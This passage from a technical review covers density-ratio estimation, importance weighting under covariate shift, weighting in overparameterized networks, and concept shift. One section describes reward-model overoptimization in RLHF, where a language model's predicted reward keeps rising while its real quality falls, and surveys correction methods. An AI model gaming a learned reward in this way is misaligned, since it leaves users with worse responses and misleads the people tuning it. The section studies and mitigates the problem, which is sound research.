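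This happens because a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while estimating the ratio poorly. Once it assigns an input to deployment with near certainty, its loss barely depends on whether it puts the odds at a thousand to one or a million to one. Rhodes and colleagues demonstrated this with a very narrow bell curve and a broad one, using 10,000 samples and a one-parameter model that could represent the true ratio exactly. The estimate was still far off, and exponential increases in sample size reduced the error only linearly. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows the same problem in ten dimensions. As the distributions move apart, the classifier's loss becomes flatter around its optimum, so very different ratios fit the data almost equally well.

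Their remedy was to cross the gap in small steps. The method creates intermediate datasets by blending examples from the two ends, trains a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the resulting ratios:

p_0(x) / p_m(x) = p_0(x)/p_1(x) · p_1(x)/p_2(x) · … · p_{m−1}(x)/p_m(x)

For the bell curves 4 apart, three evenly spaced intermediate curves would leave four gaps of 1, and no classifier could tell neighboring curves apart with more than 69% accuracy. Each task is then hard enough that the classifier must learn the ratio. Rhodes and colleagues used the method to accurately estimate mutual information, a measure of dependence between variables, at values above 30 nats, which single classifiers could not do.

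Later methods mostly refine this idea. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the chain of two-way classifiers with one classifier that distinguishes many distributions at once. Other methods take infinitely many steps and add up the rate of change of the log density along the path. *Any-Step Density Ratio Estimation via Interval-Annealed Secant Alignment* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often takes hundreds of network evaluations per example. Its method learns the average rate of change over whole intervals and needs far fewer evaluations. A third approach uses an invertible function to map both samples into a shared feature space, which leaves the ratio unchanged. As *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* notes, all of these methods need samples from both distributions, so a company cannot use them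 until it has seen some deployment inputs.

Crossing the chasm does little for importance weighting, however, because the variance is a property of the true weights. By Jensen's inequality,

E_train[w²] = E_deploy[w] ≥ exp( E_deploy[log w] ) = e^KL

At 20 nats, E[w²] is at least 485 million. For 10,000 examples to keep an effective sample size of 100, the divergence must be below 4.6 nats, far below the level of a density chasm. A telescoping estimator can estimate the weights accurately, but doing so does not reduce their size.

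### What the proofs for unbounded ratios assume

The weights between two bell curves that differ only by a shift have no upper limit, but much of the older theory assumes there is one. Recent work instead assumes a limit on how often very large weights occur.

Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, analyse neural networks trained with the least-squares and logistic objectives. They assume that the importance weights are sub-exponential, so the probability of a weight above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. Under this and some smoothness conditions, the squared error shrinks at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. That rate depends on dimension in the same way as Holzmann and Meister's. The tail condition is also quite strict. Xu and colleagues note that two bell curves of equal width with different centres violate it.

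Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, weaken the tail condition by taking a detour. They first estimate the relative density ratio, which compares deployment with a mixture of training and deployment:

φ(x) = w(x) / ( α · w(x) + 1 − α )

With α = 1/2, φ never exceeds 2, however large w becomes. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) likewise finds it much easier to estimate than the plain ratio, since the mixture always covers both distributions. Liu and colleagues then cap the estimate just below its maximum and convert it back:

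w(x) = (1 − α) · φ(x) / ( 1 − α · φ(x) )

As with the classifier's probabilities, a small change in φ can greatly change the weight in this last step. With α = 1/2, a φ of 1.98 gives a weight of 99, and a φ of 1.998 gives 999. The cap keeps the weight finite, and in the proof the cap rises as the sample grows.

Their tail assumption is that E[w^m] is finite for some m above 2. They also assume that φ is smooth in a technical sense, with a smoothness ι of at least 1/2, and that the inputs lie in a compact space (roughly, a closed and bounded region). The root-mean-square error of the weights then shrinks at least as fast as

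n^( −(1 − 4/m) · ι / (2ι + 1) )

This bound shrinks with more data only if m is above 4, so it guarantees nothing useful for weights that only meet the stated minimum. If ι = 1 and m = 8, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. The bound also contains a factor of √E[w^m], which can be very large. For two normal distributions with equal variances and means one standard deviation apart, it is about 1.2 million at m = 8. The theorem doesn't cover normal distributions, because they are unbounded, but they indicate how large the factor can be.

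Liu and colleagues also calculate how much unlabelled data weighted learning needs. If all moments of the weights are finite, weighted learning with n labelled examples needs about n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each distribution to guarantee nearly the best learning rate at every level of smoothness they consider. For 10,000 labelled examples and ι = 1, that is about a million inputs from each distribution. A company with a popular assistant could collect that many, but it would struggle to show that the ratio between two distributions of texts meets the smoothness condition.

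### Long texts and agent runs

Small differences between training and deployment texts add up. Suppose a text has 100 independent features, and each shifts by 0.4 standard deviations between training and deployment. A classifier that uses one feature can tell training inputs from deployment inputs with 58% accuracy. A classifier that uses all 100 reaches 98%, because the combined shift puts the centres of the two distributions 4 standard deviations apart, as in the last row of the table.

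Many of these differences may have nothing to do with the right answer. If deployment requests contain new dates or a new product name, a classifier can separate them perfectly from old requests, which pushes the old requests' weights toward zero even if the same policy applies to both. Summarizing the requests can remove such details, but it may also remove relevant ones. Even the full text can omit relevant facts, such as whether a tool acts on a real system or a test copy.

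Agent runs make the problem worse because the weight of a run is a product over its steps. If w_t is the density ratio for step t, the weight of a run with T steps is

w(run) = w_1 · w_2 · … · w_T

If the steps are independent, E[w²] for a whole run is the product of the E[w²] values for each step. A step with E[w²] = 1.1 reduces the effective sample size by only about 9%, but E[w²] grows to 6.7 over 20 such steps, 117 over 50 and about 13,800 over 100. With 100 steps per run, 10,000 recorded runs would have an effective sample size below 1.

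The second moment is 1.1 when the agent takes an action 10% of the time in training and 19.5% of the time in deployment, which is not a dramatic shift. After 100 such steps, a typical training run has a weight of about 0.03, and fewer than one in 1,000 runs has a weight above 100.

Real steps depend on one another, but this doesn't necessarily slow the growth. The product grows just as fast if each step has a second moment of at least 1.1 whatever happened before it. Growth is slower if the shift affects only a few steps. For instance, if users make different opening requests but the runs then unfold as before, the weight is just the ratio for the opening request.

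### When the model's own policy causes the shift

If the shift comes only from a change in a language model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its responses, engineers can calculate the ratio exactly. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. Engineers can calculate this probability for the same response under both models, then divide the new model's probability by the old model's.

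This happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses from an initial model, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with high predicted reward. As the language model changes, its responses stop resembling the ones the reward model was trained on. Their predicted reward keeps rising while their actual quality stagnates or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

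Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as covariate shift. Their input is a prompt s with two responses, a and b, and the right answer is the one people prefer. The prompts keep the same distribution and people's preferences stay the same, so both cancel out of the ratio:

w(s, a, b) = [ π_new(a|s) · π_new(b|s) ] / [ π_old(a|s) · π_old(b|s) ]

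After every 100,000 training samples, they reweight the original comparisons and retrain the reward model on them, without collecting more labels. They tested the method on writing summaries and answering chatbot requests. A larger reward model, rather than human judges, labelled the comparisons and scored the final responses against reference answers. The table gives the win rates.

| Task and model | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected method, three rounds |
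|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three training runs, and each of the others comes from one. The gains are consistent, but the weights may account for only a small part of them. Standard training penalizes the model for moving away from its initial policy, while the new method resets this reference point to the latest policy in each round. In a single-run comparison, changing only the reference point raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the improvement from the full method, which reached 71.7%.

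Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights heavily by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014 and one of a millionth into 0.986. They prove that the method finds the best reward model for the new policy as data accumulate, but the proof is for the unflattened weights, and its error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Because the experiments used flattened weights, they support the procedure as a whole more than they support the full correction.

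*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ratio to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The method caps the weights to limit the variance. In summarization tests with Llama-3.2-3B, a cap of about 2.7 worked best, with a win rate of about 92%. Higher caps let a few examples dominate the training.

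When the penalty for moving away from the initial policy was weak, most of the competing methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse, while the weighted method kept improving or levelled off. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the weighted method's responses to the reference responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. The advantage was smaller on two general benchmarks, and a competing method scored higher on one of them.

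Nguyen and colleagues attribute the stability partly to training slowing down as the model moves away from its initial policy. It slows because the recorded responses become less likely under the new policy, which shrinks their weights. The weighted objective also omits responses that the initial model could never produce, so the new model doesn't train on responses that nobody has compared.

Both methods meet several of the conditions for the covariate-shift guarantee. The ratio is known, and the rule stays fixed as long as the same judges would give the same preferences. Coverage holds formally, because a language model's output layer gives every possible response some probability, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ will never appear in the data. The variance condition fails in practice. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, training levelled off at a divergence of about 30 nats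 from the initial policy, where E[w²] is at least 10¹³. Both methods therefore flatten or cap their weights, so neither fully corrects for the shift.

The exact calculation also covers only the model's own choices. In an agent run, the probabilities of users' requests and tool results cancel out of the ratio if users and tools behave as they did in training. If their behavior also changes, engineers must estimate the ratios for requests and results from samples, which brings the same difficulties as other long texts. Engineers also need the old model's probabilities for every recorded response, which Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation when the data come from several models or an unknown one.

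## Do importance weights change what a large neural network learns?

Importance weights help in training only if they change what the model learns. They often make little difference to a large neural network that trains until it fits every example.

### Why a perfect fit cancels the weights

Importance weights affect what a model learns when it is too simple to fit all its training examples, because it has to compromise between them. An overparameterized network has more than enough parameters to fit its training data, so it doesn't have to compromise. A solution with zero loss on every example also has zero weighted loss, whatever positive weights are used.

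Many solutions usually fit the training data perfectly but can disagree about new inputs, so the importance weights could still affect which one training reaches. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. This loss never quite reaches zero. Once a linear classifier has put every training example on the correct side of its boundary, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the classifier's outputs. The examples nearest the boundary then dominate the loss, and the boundary moves towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

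*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) explains why weights don't affect the maximum-margin boundary, which depends only on the examples nearest to it. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including three copies of it, and copies don't change where the nearest examples are.

A case with two examples shows how the effect fades. Put a "check" example at x = 1 and a "no check" example at x = −1, and let the model's output be s · (x − b), where b is the boundary and s is the steepness. For large outputs, cross-entropy behaves like an exponential, so the weighted loss is about

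w · e^(−s(1 − b)) + e^(−s(1 + b))

For a given steepness s and a weight w on the "check" example, the best boundary is b = −ln(w) / (2s). With a weight of 256, the boundary is at −0.55 when s = 5 and at −0.055 when s = 50, and it moves closer to zero as training makes the model steeper. Without weights, it would be at zero throughout.

### The experiments that showed the effect fading

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in realistic networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset and varying the weight ratio between the classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), they had no clear effect on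 that number. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement somewhat easier, but the weights still mattered little.

The weights' effect also faded on two-dimensional synthetic data and in BERT, a pretrained language model that Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases. Weights are unnecessary when a model class contains the true rule, which might explain the result for cats and dogs, since each photograph has one right answer. To test this explanation, they flipped 5% of the training labels. The network could still fit every example, and the weights still had little effect.

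Some forms of regularization, which restrains how closely a model fits its data, changed the result:

- L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect. It stops the outputs from growing without limit, which in the example above would keep s small.
- Batch normalization rescales signals inside the network. In a residual network that used it, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but not once Byrd and Lipton removed it. They could not say why.
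- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect. It doesn't penalize large parameters.

Relying on L2 regularization is awkward because the size of the correction depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to how deployment differs from training. Removing examples from one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss did not undo this.

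### What the theory proves

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, the weights affect the speed of training but not its end point. After t steps of gradient descent, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

[ ln n + D(p*‖w) + M ] / ( γ* · ln t )

Here n is the number of examples, M limits the size of the weights and γ* is the largest possible margin. p* measures how much each example determines the maximum-margin boundary, and D(p*‖w) is the KL divergence between p* and the weights. Weights that emphasize examples near the boundary can therefore speed up training, whether or not those examples are common in deployment. The bound shrinks with the logarithm of t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million.

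Their result for nonlinear networks is weaker. It shows that, for certain networks trained with a vanishing L2-style penalty, the margin approaches its maximum whatever the importance weights. Two networks can have the same margin and still make different predictions on new inputs, so this doesn't prove that weighted and unweighted training produce the same network. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the argument to importance weights that change during training.

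Real training runs usually stop long before these limits, so the effect of weights earlier in training matters. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that even a network's final layer, trained alone, converged extremely slowly to the maximum-margin solution. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights ends at the same solution.

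### Losses that keep the weights relevant

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy and propose a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/z, where z is the margin. In the two-example case, the weighted loss becomes

w / ( s(1 − b) ) + 1 / ( s(1 + b) )

The steepness now divides both terms equally, so it does not affect the best boundary. With a weight of 256, the boundary stays at about −0.88 however long training continues.

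They also prove that this can affect accuracy. In a label-shift problem with far more dimensions than examples, the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least 1/8 when the training classes are sufficiently unbalanced. Under suitable conditions, the error of a classifier trained with the new loss falls to zero as the problem grows, but the proof uses weights near the cube of the imbalance. For a 10:1 imbalance, that weight is about 1,000, while the density ratio would be 10.

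The experiments used cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance, and a small sample of celebrity photographs from CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour. The test sets were balanced. The table gives test accuracy for cross-entropy first, then for the polynomial loss. "Enlarged" weights are density ratios raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA.

| Training | Cats and dogs | CelebA |
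|---|---|---|
| No weights, full fit | 60.5% / 56.4% | 79.6% / 78.5% |
| Density-ratio weights, full fit | 57.8% / 60.4% | 79.3% / 80.7% |
| Enlarged weights, full fit | 57.4% / 63.0% | 78.7% / 82.7% |
| Density-ratio weights, early stopping | 62.5% / 63.4% | 84.9% / 84.0% |

When the network fitted all its data, the weights helped only with the polynomial loss. But cross-entropy with early stopping, which ends training before the fit is perfect, did about as well as the fully fitted polynomial loss on cats and dogs, and better on CelebA. The polynomial loss results show that overparameterization alone does not make weights useless, but engineers who can stop training early may not need this new loss.

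### Rare groups and memorized exceptions

A network can have high average accuracy and still do poorly on a rare group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studies worst-group training, which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the species. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network trained to minimize average loss was right on 97.3% of test images, but on only 60.0% of those in the group where it did worst. The paper also uses CelebA, where blond men are rare, and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

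| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group loss, standard training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Worst-group loss, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Standard training fitted nearly every example in every group, so changing the objective helped little except on Waterbirds. Early stopping created a trade-off between groups, and the objective then determined which group did worse. Strong L2 penalties had a similar effect on the two image datasets. In a separate comparison with tuned regularization, fixed weights raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, but lowered it from 66.4% to 64.8% on MultiNLI.

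A network can fit the rare group's training examples and still fail on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, attribute this to memorization, where the network fits individual examples through details that don't carry over to others. A network that judges birds by their background has to memorize only the few birds on unusual backgrounds. If the birds are harder to recognize than the backgrounds, a network that judges by the bird may have to memorize more examples. Training tends to favor the solution that needs less memorization. On CelebA, with weights that gave each group equal influence, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the largest networks had errors above 60%.

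The same could happen to the assistant that learned to check dangerous requests only when they come from outsiders. If the training data included a few dangerous requests from employees, a large network could memorize them, keep the wrong rule for everything else, and reach zero loss under any importance weights. The assistant might then fail to check the next employee's request to delete the backups, even with full coverage and exact weights.

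Removing examples from the large groups raises the wrong rule's training error, because the exceptions become a larger share of the data. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA training images, balanced across groups, had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Exact balance may not be necessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated a simplified classifier's accuracy on balanced test data for 117,649 training mixes. The balanced mix gave 92.1%, and about a tenth of all mixes gave 91.8% or more.

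### Retraining only the last layer

Engineers can also retrain only the last layer of a trained network on new data. This layer often has too few parameters to fit every example, so importance weights again affect what it learns. Even then, the density ratio is not always the best weight.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight that minimizes the error of the worse-off of two classes, for squared loss and bell-curve data. If the rare class makes up a share π of the examples, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight is

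(1 − π)/π + [ (1 − π)/π − 1 ] · δ / (2π − δ)

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, this gives 7, while the usual ratio is 4. If δ is 2π or more, no finite weight can equalize the two error rates.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, find that weights smaller than the density ratio can be better when the aim is low average loss in deployment. In their linear regression example, if a group makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the deployment data, the density ratio gives it a weight of 5. With 99 features, 1,000 examples, and both the noise variance and the gap between the groups set to 1, the best weight is about 2.9. The smaller weight accepts some bias in exchange for less variance, as flattened weights do.

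### Language models and a single pass over the data

Most of the networks in these experiments trained on each example many times. A large language model may train on most passages only about once during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Its loss also stays well above zero, because several words could plausibly come next.

Both differences suggest that weights should have more influence. Xu and colleagues prove that when a linear model cannot separate all its data, the weights help determine the final solution. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) note that trade-offs between losses arise naturally in generative models. A single pass also resembles early stopping, since a heavily weighted passage changes the model more and there are no later passes to even out the difference.

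This is an inference, because none of these experiments pretrained a language model with and without importance weights. There are also two reasons to expect less benefit. A model close to the true probabilities would need no importance weights, and giving a passage a weight of 100 has about the same average effect on training as showing it 100 times, so very large weights could bring back the memorization that a single pass through the data tends to avoid.

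Fine-tuning is closer to what researchers have tested. Engineers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment, predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights can therefore still have an effect after a normal fine-tuning run, but a long run on a small dataset may erase it. An engineer can check for an effect by training the same model several times with and without weights, from different random starting points, and comparing the predictions on held-out inputs. If weighted and unweighted runs differ no more than two unweighted runs do, the weights have made no measurable difference.

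## What goes wrong when the right answers themselves change?

Importance weights change how much each training example counts, but not its answer. So even exact weights leave an error if the rule p(y|x) changes between training and deployment.

### The error that perfect weights leave

Let L_old(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the training rule, and L_new(x) its expected loss under the deployment rule:

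L_old(x) = Σ p_train(y|x) · loss(f(x), y)

L_new(x) = Σ p_deploy(y|x) · loss(f(x), y)

Both sums run over the possible answers y. With coverage and exact weights, the weighted training risk equals the average of L_old(x) over deployment inputs. The true deployment risk is the average of L_new(x) over the same inputs. Subtracting one from the other gives the error that remains:

R_deploy(f) − E_train[ w(x) · loss(f(x), y) ] = E_deploy[ L_new(x) − L_old(x) ]

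Suppose that in the same month, the company's new line of business raises unusual requests from 10% to 50% of the total, and its policy on customer data raises the share of routine requests that need a check from 5% to 29%. The simple assistant still flags every unusual request and passes every routine one.

- Weighted training error: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%
- Deployment error: 0.5 × 29% + 0.5 × 40% = 34.5%

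The gap is 12 percentage points because the rule for routine requests changed by 24 points and half of the deployment requests are routine. More training data would not shrink the gap. It would only reduce the standard error of the weighted estimate, from about 1 point with 10,000 labelled training requests to about 0.1 with a million, which would make the company more confident in the wrong number.

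The gap would be larger if the mix of requests had stayed the same. Every weight would then equal 1, so the correction would do nothing and the estimate would be about 22 points too low. The gap can also disappear by chance. If the new policy also raised the share of unusual requests needing a check from 60% to 84%, the assistant's error on them would fall from 40% to 16%, exactly offsetting the extra errors on routine requests. An accurate weighted estimate is therefore weak evidence that the rule has stayed the same.

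Training has the same problem. An assistant that learns a separate probability for each kind of request will learn 5% for routine ones, with or without importance weights. If missing a needed check is ten times as bad as making an unneeded one, the assistant should check whenever the probability exceeds about 9%. Its 5% estimate is below that threshold, so it will pass routine requests that it ought to check, and more training data from before the policy change will not correct this.

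Weighting can turn a good model into a bad one. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs all fall in a narrow band at the top, say from 0.9 to 1. In training, the right answer is "yes" below 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again above 0.9. The model can only choose a cutoff and answer "yes" below it. The best cutoff without weights is 0.7, so the model answers "no" to every deployment input. Weighting moves the best cutoff to 1, so the model answers "yes" to all of them. With the same training data and deployment inputs, this change reduces the deployment error from 100% to 0% if the rule has stayed the same, but raises it from 0% to 100% if the answers in the top band have flipped.

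### Two worlds with the same data

Better use of unlabelled inputs cannot solve this problem. Consider two worlds with the same training distribution and the same deployment inputs, but with opposite yes/no answers in deployment. A model with a deployment error rate of e in one world therefore has an error rate of 1 − e in the other. A learning method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must produce the same model in both. The larger of e and 1 − e is at least 50%, so no method can guarantee an error rate below 50% in both worlds.

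The same argument applies to estimates of a model's error. If the error is 10% in one world, it is 90% in the other, and any single estimate will be at least 40 percentage points off in one of them.

The argument also works when the right answers may have reversed for only part of the data. Suppose the company knows that its policy still applies to 80% of requests but knows nothing about the right answers for the other 20%. Across the two worlds, errors on those requests add a total of 20 percentage points to the error rate, so they add at least 10 in one of the worlds.

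In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on estimating deployment accuracy. Even an engineer who knows the full training distribution and the full distribution of deployment inputs can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p_deploy(y|x). If two remain possible, some classifier has a different error rate under each.

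Assuming covariate shift with coverage leaves only one possible rule, and so does assuming label shift, but the two rules are different. When unusual requests rose from 10% to 22% in the company's logs, the simple assistant's error rate was about 13% if this was a covariate shift and 17% if it was a label shift. Garg and colleagues prove for a similar example with two bell curves that the two error rates differ for every classifier, so any method that estimates the error rate correctly under one kind of shift gets it wrong under the other.

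The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues are more surprising because they hold under covariate shift. One construction places the training inputs at odd multiples of a small step and the deployment inputs at even multiples. Every training input has the answer "no", and the deployment inputs are either all "yes" or all "no". Both possibilities satisfy the covariate-shift assumption that each input keeps its answer, because no input occurs in both distributions. The two sets of inputs also look very similar, since any interval contains nearly the same share of each.

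| Result | What the engineer may assume | What the engineer may not assume |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues, theorem 1 | Covariate shift, and some model in the class that does well in both training and deployment | Similar input distributions |
| Ben-David and colleagues, theorem 2 | Covariate shift, and similar input distributions | A model in the class that does well in both |
| Garg and colleagues | Full knowledge of the training distribution and of the deployment inputs | Any restriction on the shift or the classifier |

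All three results also assume that no labelled deployment examples are available. In both theorems of Ben-David and colleagues, for any learning method, there is a labelling of the deployment inputs that leads to an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half, however large the samples. The two assumptions that the theorems consider separately suffice when both hold, even without covariate shift.

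Although these constructions lack coverage, Ben-David and colleagues argue that they are still relevant to importance weighting. Giving the missing inputs a tiny training probability, they say, would restore coverage without changing the outcome, because samples of a realistic size would still not contain them. They add that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the two samples rarely share an input, so any pattern of answers is consistent with covariate shift. The full texts of requests fit this description well, so to test whether the rule has changed, the company has to assume that similar texts have similar answers.

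Stronger assumptions help, but they don't always limit how many examples are needed. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even when a simple model fits deployment perfectly and the two distributions are closely related, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are easier to collect.

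Another approach is testable learning, described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), in which the learner must either produce a low-risk model or reject the deployment sample. Rejection can protect against unfamiliar inputs, but a learner that receives the same data in two worlds must accept in both or reject in both, even if the right answers differ.

### Inputs for which training has no rule

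It is unclear what a change of rule would mean for an input x that never occurs in training. The conditional probability p_train(y|x) is p_train(x,y) divided by p_train(x), which here is zero divided by zero. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that probability theory then allows p_train(y|x) to take any value, because the choice does not affect the training distribution.

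This undermines some well-known guarantees. Under a 2019 bound by Zhao and co-authors, the deployment risk is at most the sum of three terms: the training risk, a distance between the two input distributions, and the average difference between the old and new answers. The last term is averaged over training inputs or deployment inputs, whichever gives the smaller value. If 10% of deployment requests are of a kind absent from training, the average over deployment inputs can vary by up to 10 percentage points depending on which "old" answers someone assigns to those requests, and no training data can determine which answers to assign.

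The employee's request to delete the backups is such a case. The training data contain no old answer for it, so we cannot tell from them whether the right answer has changed. The answer stayed the same only in the sense that the written policy already required a check. Classifying the case as covariate shift therefore depends on the policy, just as diagnosing goal misgeneralization depends on the goal the designers intended.

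Chen and Xia propose a definition of concept shift that does not require coverage. It pairs training inputs with deployment inputs using optimal transport, which turns one distribution into the other with the least total movement, and compares the answers within each pair. With labelled examples from both distributions, engineers can estimate the size of the shift and use it to bound the deployment risk, provided that the model's output and the loss do not change too abruptly. But unlike the usual definition, this one can count a change in the inputs alone as concept shift. If the right answer is a number that rises steadily with x, and deployment inputs have higher values of x, the paired answers differ even though the rule has not changed.

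### When a stable rule appears to change

Sometimes p(y|x) changes only because x leaves something out. Suppose that 2% of routine requests from established customers need a check, compared with 40% of those from new customers, and that the text doesn't show which kind of customer sent the request. If new customers send 8% of routine requests in training, 5% of routine requests need a check. If they send 71% in deployment, 29% need one. These figures match those for the policy change, but no policy has changed here. An assistant that also received the age of the customer's account would face an ordinary covariate shift, and weights based on that input would correct it.

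The customer's status is a confounder if it affects both the text of a request and whether the request needs a check. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show in *When Shift Happens* that a change in the distribution of a hidden confounder can change p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) at once. In one of their simulations, y rises with x within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Adding an input that carried information about the confounder improved predictions in new environments.

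In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) apply this idea to text. They assume the rule stays fixed given the full text X and any relevant outside facts Z, such as the text's author. But engineers compute their weights from a numerical representation of the text, h(X), which can lose information a human reader would notice. The rule can therefore appear to change given h(X) even when it is stable given X and Z.

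They bound the resulting error in the estimated deployment risk:

|error| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

Engineers can estimate two of these quantities from their data:

- σ is the typical error in predicting the model's loss from h(X).
- ν² is the second moment of the weights computed from h(X).

The other three depend on the omitted information:

- C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in the loss that the omitted information would explain.
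- C_D² is the proportion by which the second moment of the weights would grow if the weights used the omitted information.
- ρ measures how closely the errors in predicting the loss line up with the errors in the weights.

For the routine requests above, the representation records only that a request is routine, so every weight is 1 and ν = 1. The assistant passes all of them, which gives σ = 0.22. With the customer records, the company could calculate C_Y = 0.47, C_D = 2.3 and ρ = 1. The bound is then 24 percentage points, equal to the true gap between 5% and 29%. Without the records, the company would have to guess these values. If it guessed 0.5 for C_D and got the others right, the bound would be only 5 points. The bound also requires coverage for the full text and the outside facts, because C_D is finite only with that coverage.

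Lin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, using competition mathematics. For the training distribution, they used MATH, a public set of problems that the model had probably seen in training. For the deployment distributions, they used two altered versions of MATH, one with changes to surface details such as the numbers and one with changes to the logic of the problems. The standard estimate, which combined importance weights with a second model that predicted the loss, was too optimistic for both versions, and more so when the logic had changed.

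Most of the simpler text representations hardly distinguished the original problems from those with altered logic. Because they did not capture the change, their ν² was close to 1 and the weights were nearly equal, which an engineer would normally take as a good sign. Representations from GPT-4.1 itself captured more of the difference and appeared to omit the least.

In this test, the researchers found the strength of the omitted variables by raising it until the bound matched the true performance, and measuring true performance requires labelled deployment examples. Without labels, they suggest hiding some known features and measuring how much difference this makes. That gives a plausible scale, but the information actually missing could matter more than the hidden features.

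The bound can also serve as a training objective. On product reviews with artificial labels, where the strength of the omitted variables was known, the advantage of training on the bound over standard weighting grew with that strength. On two real datasets, a moderate allowance for omitted variables improved performance, but larger ones eventually hurt it. The best value of ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 for rating the emotion in sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech, so a value that suits one task can be much too large or too small for another.

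### How often the rule changes in practice

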